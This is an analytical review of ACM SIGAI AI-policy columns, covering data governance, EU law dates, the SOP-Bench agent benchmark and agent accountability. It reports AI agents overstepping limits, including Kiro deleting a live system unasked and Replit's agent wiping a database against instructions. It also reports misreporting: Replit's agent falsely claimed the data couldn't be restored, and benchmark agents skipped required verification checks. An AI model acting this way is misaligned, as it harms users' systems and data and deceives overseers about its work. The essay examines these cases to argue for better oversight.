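In ACM SIGAI's *AI Data* (2020), published on 27 August, Medsker complained that people often ignore data when they discuss the ethics and operation of AI. Even a perfectly built system can do harm if trained on biased or low-quality data. His main example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released that summer, which he said had "ethics issues on steroids". He explained that such a model suggests words to follow the text it receives, so someone could feed it a person's social media posts, produce new text in the same style and use it to influence public opinion.

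This was a good early warning, but Medsker weakened it by mistakenly calling GPT-3 "open-source", an error that remained when AIhub republished the column three months later. OpenAI had kept the model private and let approved users access it through an online service. His case would have been stronger if he had pointed out that outsiders couldn't inspect the model or its full training data.

His remedy was data governance, meaning that an organisation should know what data it has, where the data came from, and how and why people use it. He took this from James Cotton of Information Builders. The advice is sensible, but Information Builders sold data management software and so stood to gain from it.

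Medsker gave no evidence that policymakers in particular were neglecting data, and his own coverage suggests otherwise. The 2019 order told officials to ask the public which federal datasets needed better access or quality, and the research plan included a strategy on shared datasets. But those measures were mostly meant to give researchers more data, so his claim is more plausible if he meant that policymakers paid too little attention to where data comes from and whether it is biased.

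ACM SIGAI's *Data for AI* (2021) developed the theme in an interview with Eric Daimler, who had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House. Daimler wanted policymakers to think about the whole system that collects, moves and uses data. "More data does not lead to better outcomes", he argued, but better data infrastructure does.

One was interoperability, the ability of different organisations' data to work together. Daimler cited a 2016 Commerce Department finding that a midsize trucking company needed six months on average to bring a new supplier into its systems. He wanted companies to agree on what their data means, and the government to define standards and fund research.

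The other was provenance, a record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. If a bank refuses a small business loan, someone should be able to trace the decision back to the exact data that the loan officer had. Daimler said traceability laws already existed, but the authorities had rarely enforced them because companies lacked the technology to comply. He believed that applied category theory, a branch of mathematics, had removed that excuse by making it possible to prove that data keeps its integrity as it moves between systems. Such a proof would be useful, but it can't show that the original data, such as a credit history, was true or fair.

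Daimler was also selling the solution he recommended. The biography under the interview describes him as founder and chief executive of Conexus, which was developing a "patent-pending platform" for combining data, built on category theory. Medsker disclosed this interest but didn't ask about it, or about competing methods. Daimler also said that his bias "remains against regulation as a first-step". He preferred a voluntary standard like LEED, the certification scheme for green buildings, which is close to Medsker's own idea of endorsements. Daimler may still be right about trucking companies and loans, but Medsker introduced Daimler's ideas as "part of the basis for ACM SIGAI Public Policy recommendations", so they needed a second opinion from someone without a commercial interest.

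### News from abroad

Medsker's coverage of other countries was much thinner and consisted mostly of pointers. The best tracking was in his July 2019 post, which summarised the AI principles that ministers from the G20 group of major economies had just adopted. Under the principles, developers and users of AI should be fair, accountable and transparent, and governments should help workers through training. Medsker explained that the G20 had drawn on principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which he had mentioned in an earlier post.

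In April 2020 Medsker briefly quoted a Politico report that Germany's government had switched to a decentralised design for its coronavirus contact-tracing app, the approach that Apple and Google supported. In a decentralised system each phone, rather than a central server, works out whether its owner has been near an infected person, so the authorities learn less about people's contacts. Medsker didn't explain this, and the app hardly counted as AI.

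In 2020 Medsker covered the Alan Turing Institute's guidance, which David Leslie had written in 2019 to help British public bodies use AI ethically and safely. He listed the six kinds of harm the guidance covers, from bias to unreliable results, and quoted its advice to build good practice into every stage of a project. The item reported no new policy, but it was probably the most practical of the international items because members could apply the advice to their own work.

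In the first issue of *AI and Ethics*, three scholars suggested that the G20 set up a committee to coordinate AI governance. Medsker reproduced a summary of their article without mentioning that he co-edits the journal or assessing whether governments were likely to agree.

On the EU's planned Data Governance Act, Medsker quoted the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, but no defender of the EU's approach. The think tank praised the goal of sharing more data but objected that a draft would force some data to stay in Europe and undermine free trade. He had also relied on it for his analysis of Trump's order and for a comparison of China, the EU and the United States. On the EU's plans for AI itself, he posted only notices for a conference and an online summit, with the organisers' descriptions of the issues. The European Commission published its proposal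 for an AI law on 21 April 2021, as the column and the blog were becoming inactive, and he doesn't seem to have reported it at the time.

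## Generative and agentic AI

Medsker had warned about GPT-3 in 2020, but his column and blog were quiet when ChatGPT made such systems famous at the end of 2022. In 2023 he published a post on ACM SIGAI's blog about generative AI, which produces text, images, computer code and other content. A note at the top said that a human, not a generative tool, had compiled the post.

The main item was a set of principles that ACM's US and European policy committees issued on 27 June 2023. Four were new and dealt with ownership, people's control of their personal data, the correction of errors, and limits on the use of generative AI. The committees adapted another four from their 2022 principles, including those on transparency and environmental impact, and kept the remaining five as they were. They thought generative AI could cause "significant or even catastrophic harm" and that existing safeguards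 probably wouldn't be enough. Medsker also summarised ACM's TechBrief on the subject, which called for regulation at every stage from design to deployment, in proportion to each product's risks.

For readers who teach or hire, the most useful part was a warning, taken from a statement still in draft, about software that is supposed to detect AI-written text. According to the draft, universities, employers, media companies and government agencies all wanted such detectors, but none was accurate or fair enough to be the sole basis for an important decision, and nobody should treat a detector's output as proof. The post gave no error rates, but the advice makes sense even for a good detector. One that wrongly flagged 1% of human writing would flag 500 out of 50,000 essays that students had written themselves.

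### January 2026: the year in review

The relaunched column began with Medsker's review of 2025, which also appeared on AIhub as *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026). The review covers about a dozen subjects, from deepfakes to energy use, in a few sentences each.

Its boldest claim is that refusing to deploy generative AI "can be ethically justified". Medsker gives institutions, not individual users, the main responsibility for deciding when not to use AI. He later goes further and calls support for resistance and refusal "an essential ethical goal". He had been much more cautious about facial recognition. He gives no example of an institution that refused and no test for deciding when to refuse, though ACM's 2022 principle on legitimacy and competency would have supplied such a test.

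Nearly all of Medsker's forecasts for 2026 contain "may", "might" or "could", which makes them hard to prove wrong. His forecast about agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, using tools, without approval of each step) has held up best. He expected agents to move from pilot projects into real use and to lead to arguments about accountability, security and testing. In August, IBA Global Insight's *AI accountability* (2026) reported that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had revealed that their models inadvertently hacked other organisations during tests, which made calls for accountability more urgent.

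He also thought international action on people's likenesses might speed up and make unauthorised synthetic identities a distinct civil offence. In June, according to a headline in Tech Policy Press' *AI ethics* section, EU lawmakers moved to ban "nudifiers", software that makes fake nude images of real people. This is a much narrower step in the direction he predicted.

The review covers little US policy. Medsker reports that President Trump overturned President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and expects friction with the EU as a result. He doesn't mention the order on a national AI policy framework that Trump signed on 11 December 2025, eight weeks before ACM SIGAI (2026) posted the issue. In an article reprinted in the blog post *Conflict ahead?* (2026), the lawyer Corey Bartkus connected that order with a federal push to eliminate state AI rules. Illinois, Texas and Colorado were due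 to bring in laws on AI at work in 2026. The conflict between federal and state governments probably mattered more to most American readers than the one with Europe.

Medsker's claims about USTPC are the hardest to check. His only source for its views on agents, children and job training is the same general list that he cites for its stance on facial recognition. He gives no reference for his claim that its guidance influenced policy discussions in healthcare, finance and critical infrastructure. Elsewhere he writes that the BBC took legal action against the AI company Perplexity in June, but the article he cites is about a threat to do so.

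### April 2026: literacy and benchmarks

Rohith Nama of Amazon wrote the April column, on what he calls "agentic literacy debt". He develops the idea in *Agentic Literacy Debt* (2026), a paper in the journal that Medsker co-edits. The debt is the gap between what agents do and what people understand of them, including the citizens on whose behalf the agents act. AI literacy usually means being able to judge an answer, for example by spotting an invented fact, but Nama argues that people now need to be able to govern AI as well. He considers the gap structural and doesn't expect curriculum changes to close it. This helps explain why his proposals focus on permissions and disclosures, since people need to know what access an agent has before they can sensibly limit it.

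Nama could draw on his own work in criticising the benchmarks that companies use to choose agents. He co-wrote *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether agents can follow standard operating procedures, the written steps that a business sets for its staff. Human experts wrote procedures for tasks such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and checking the identity of a business. An AI model generated the tools and data, which the experts then checked. The benchmark has 2,411 tasks in 12 areas of business. An agent gets the procedure, the details of a case and a set of simulated tools, and succeeds if its final answer matches the correct one.

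They tested 11 models with two kinds of agent software. A "function-calling" agent calls tools until it has an answer, while a "ReAct" agent alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. Scores depended heavily on the procedure. The best combination of model and software got every patient registration right, but the best score for checking a business was under 60%.

The finding that attracts most attention is that newer models don't guarantee better performance. As evidence, Nandi and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4, at 72.4%, with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 63.3%. Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) repeat this in the conference version of the paper. But Opus and Sonnet are different product lines, and Opus is the larger model. Comparing each model with its own successor gives smaller differences:

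| Model | ReAct | Function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.4% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.7% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 67.5% |

The newer models still did worse than the older ones with ReAct, by 4 to 5 points, but the differences almost disappeared with function calling. Scores vary so much between procedures that the average for Opus 4 with ReAct has a standard error of 8 points. A paired comparison would be more precise, because all the models faced the same procedures, but these results are weak evidence that the newer models had become worse.

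A retest suggests that some of the failures came from the benchmark itself. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, rewrote the procedures to name the exact tool for each step, state the thresholds for decisions and explain what to do in unusual cases. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, went from 61% to 83%. They also found a bug in the warehouse inspection tasks that made the right procedure produce the wrong answer in 41% of cases.

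Their most worrying result is that, when checking businesses, the four models reached 31% to 49% of their correct answers without using any of the verification tools the procedure required. A bank's regulator would not accept a check that never happened, even if the answer was right. Giving the agent one step at a time almost eliminated such answers across the benchmark, though the more capable models then became slightly less accurate overall. These unverified answers support Nama's concern about benchmarks better than the comparison of old and new models does, because a benchmark that marks only the final answer counts them as successes.

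### Have newer models changed the result?

The models in the original SOP-Bench comparison date from 2025 or earlier. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% on SOP-Bench with one set of agent software and 85% with another. This test almost certainly covered only a small part of the benchmark, so its results don't show that the old scores are obsolete. The agent with the perfect score read 2.02 million tokens (the pieces of words that models process). That would be about 840 tokens per task if it had attempted all 2,411 tasks, but the average procedure alone is about 1,400 tokens long.

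Other benchmarks of office work mostly show newer models doing better. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test on large companies' data, GPT-6.1 Sol beat its predecessor by 12.8 points. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information. Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 64.0 on it with a ReAct agent, compared with 52.2 for Haiku 4.5, but barely improved on one of the three types of task.

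There are exceptions. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 on 150 agent tasks and found that "newer and cheaper" did not simply mean "better". In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and the older GPT-5.4 both scored about 66%, but this doesn't test an upgrade because the models come from different companies. SOP-Bench's advice to test a new model on your own tasks before switching is still good, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the 2025 scores that agents aren't improving.

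### July 2026: who answers for an agent?

Medsker wrote the July column with Sumit Virmani. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that agents can now cause serious harm without any reliable way to decide who is responsible or to compensate the victims. They give three causes:

- Distributed causation: no single person or company controls every step that leads to the harm.
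- Execution velocity: agents act faster than people can intervene.
- Gaps in legal and ethical norms: the law expects humans to make decisions one after another, and it doesn't fit several interacting agents whose behaviour is partly random.

They illustrate the problem with three cases. In December 2025, Amazon engineers used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a defect in a service that shows customers their cloud costs. Without asking anyone, Kiro deleted the live system to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error", because the engineer had broader permissions than appropriate. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but it hadn't extended the rule to agents.

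The second case is from 2025, when Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding platform Replit. He had told its agent not to touch live data, but on the ninth day it wiped a database of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It also created over 4,000 fake user records and reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored it himself. Replit later separated development from live systems and improved its recovery tools.

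In the third case, Jake Moffatt followed incorrect advice from Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal disagreed in 2024 and awarded him C$812. Medsker and Virmani accept that accountability worked here, but they think it worked only because the harm was small and clear, with one victim and one obvious cause.

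### Does "autonomous" hide human decisions?

Medsker and Virmani blame part of the problem on the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for software that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for beings that can give themselves moral laws. A company that attributes an accident to "autonomous behavior" can therefore draw attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and chose to deploy it.

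This is a sensible warning, but only the Air Canada case illustrates it well, and there the tribunal rejected the airline's argument. Amazon blamed permissions rather than Kiro's autonomy, and permissions are exactly the kind of human decision that Medsker and Virmani want incident reports to identify. Their better objection is that Amazon blamed an individual when the company was partly at fault for not having an approval rule. They also write that no human could have prevented the outage, but the narrower permissions they recommend would have prevented it. In discussing Replit, they write that the agent "lied", which is the language of moral agency they had just warned against.

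Timaite and Castelle make a broader version of the argument in *Agents without Agency*, where they reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system. On that view, an investigation of the Kiro outage should examine the software, the engineer and the approval rule together, which is close to what Medsker and Virmani recommend.

The column's use of the philosopher Luciano Floridi is less convincing. Medsker and Virmani credit him with the distinction between moral agents, who have duties and can answer for their actions, and moral patients, whom others can harm. They conclude that current AI systems are at most moral patients. But Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that software can be a moral agent, because it can do good or harm without having a mind or bearing responsibility. Medsker and Virmani cite a different paper,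 from 2018, which mainly recommends principles and policies for AI. The mistake doesn't invalidate their argument, since Floridi's view also leaves humans responsible, but readers will think he holds nearly the opposite of his published position.

### Human review, then and now

Companies often respond to worries about agents by promising a "human in the loop" who approves what the agent does. Medsker and Virmani think this person often serves as a "liability shield", taking the blame for a system that someone else built. They set three conditions for real oversight. Reviewers need enough time to think, and they need to know why the agent proposes an action, what data it used and whether anyone can undo the result. The system must also enforce a reviewer's refusal so that the agent can't ignore it.

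Medsker was more optimistic in a 2021 post on ACM SIGAI's blog. He recommended human-centred AI, Ben Shneiderman's approach to design, in which computers should enhance and empower people rather than replace them. Medsker liked its emphasis on human control, but he didn't ask whether the people in control would have the time, information or authority to exercise it. The two positions are compatible, because the July column makes a case for better human control, not less. Still, the July column doesn't mention Shneiderman, and an explanation of what had changed since 2021 would have been helpful.

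The condition about time also has a drawback, which Medsker and Virmani mention only briefly. Much of an agent's value comes from its speed, and carefully reviewing every action would remove most of that value. Human review therefore makes most sense for a few dangerous or irreversible actions, with other protections for the rest.

### Five remedies, with or without new laws

Medsker and Virmani propose five remedies:

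- Precise language: reports of "autonomous behavior" should name the human decisions that made it possible.
- Traceable records: systems should log each tool call and the data involved as the agent acts, since its later explanations may be false.
- Genuine human override: reviewers should have the information, time and power described above.
- Minimal footprint: agents should have the narrowest permissions that their task requires, prefer reversible actions and ask before exceeding their authority.
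- Avenues of contestation: people affected should have access to incident logs, a designated legal person who is responsible, and a specialist body to hear their case.

Minimal footprint is the strongest of these, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Lemkin had only told the agent not to make changes, but an agent without permission to write to the live database could not have wiped it. The case for records is also strong, because in the tests by Schabert and Peters, only the logs of tool calls showed that agents had skipped the required checks.

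Medsker and Virmani conclude that "none of this requires a new regulatory cycle". That is true of the first four remedies, which a company can adopt today, but a company can't set up a specialist tribunal or force its competitors to open their logs. ACM's 2023 TechBrief called for governments to act. Careless companies can also save money by ignoring voluntary measures.

A draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, would change that incentive. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would clearly cover a developer whose model hacks an outside organisation during a test. It might not help someone like Lemkin, a customer rather than a third party, and it targets developers, not businesses like Air Canada that deploy chatbots. The bill isn't law, so Medsker and Virmani are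 right that practitioners shouldn't wait for it, but it addresses a problem that good practice alone can't solve.

They also exaggerate how far regulators have retreated. They cite only European evidence, namely the delay to the EU AI Act and the withdrawal of a proposed directive on AI liability. They leave out the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. They also don't discuss US policy, although Tech Policy Press had published a critique of accountability gaps in a new executive order on AI six weeks before ACM SIGAI (2026) posted the issue on 29 July.

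### Three dates for one law

The three columns give different dates for the main duties under the EU AI Act. Medsker's January column says they began in June 2025, Nama's April column gives August 2026, and the July column says meaningful enforcement has moved to 2027–2028.

The Act took effect in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff, applied from 2 February 2025. Duties for makers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems in hiring, credit and education, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for those products.

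Nama's date therefore matches the original law, and the July dates match the Commission's proposal. Medsker and Virmani treat the delay as settled while still calling it a proposal, and they don't say that the European Parliament and the Council had to approve it. They also cite Article 25 of the Act for the duties of organisations that deploy high-risk systems, but those duties are mainly in Article 26.

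The January date is wrong, and no stage of the EU AI Act began in June 2025. The strict assessments that Medsker said high-risk systems "now face" were not yet compulsory when he wrote. These errors weaken his claim that 2025 was the year AI regulation became operational, as does his main American example, which was the removal of a rule. An employer who relied on the column would have believed that its hiring software already needed a formal assessment under EU law.
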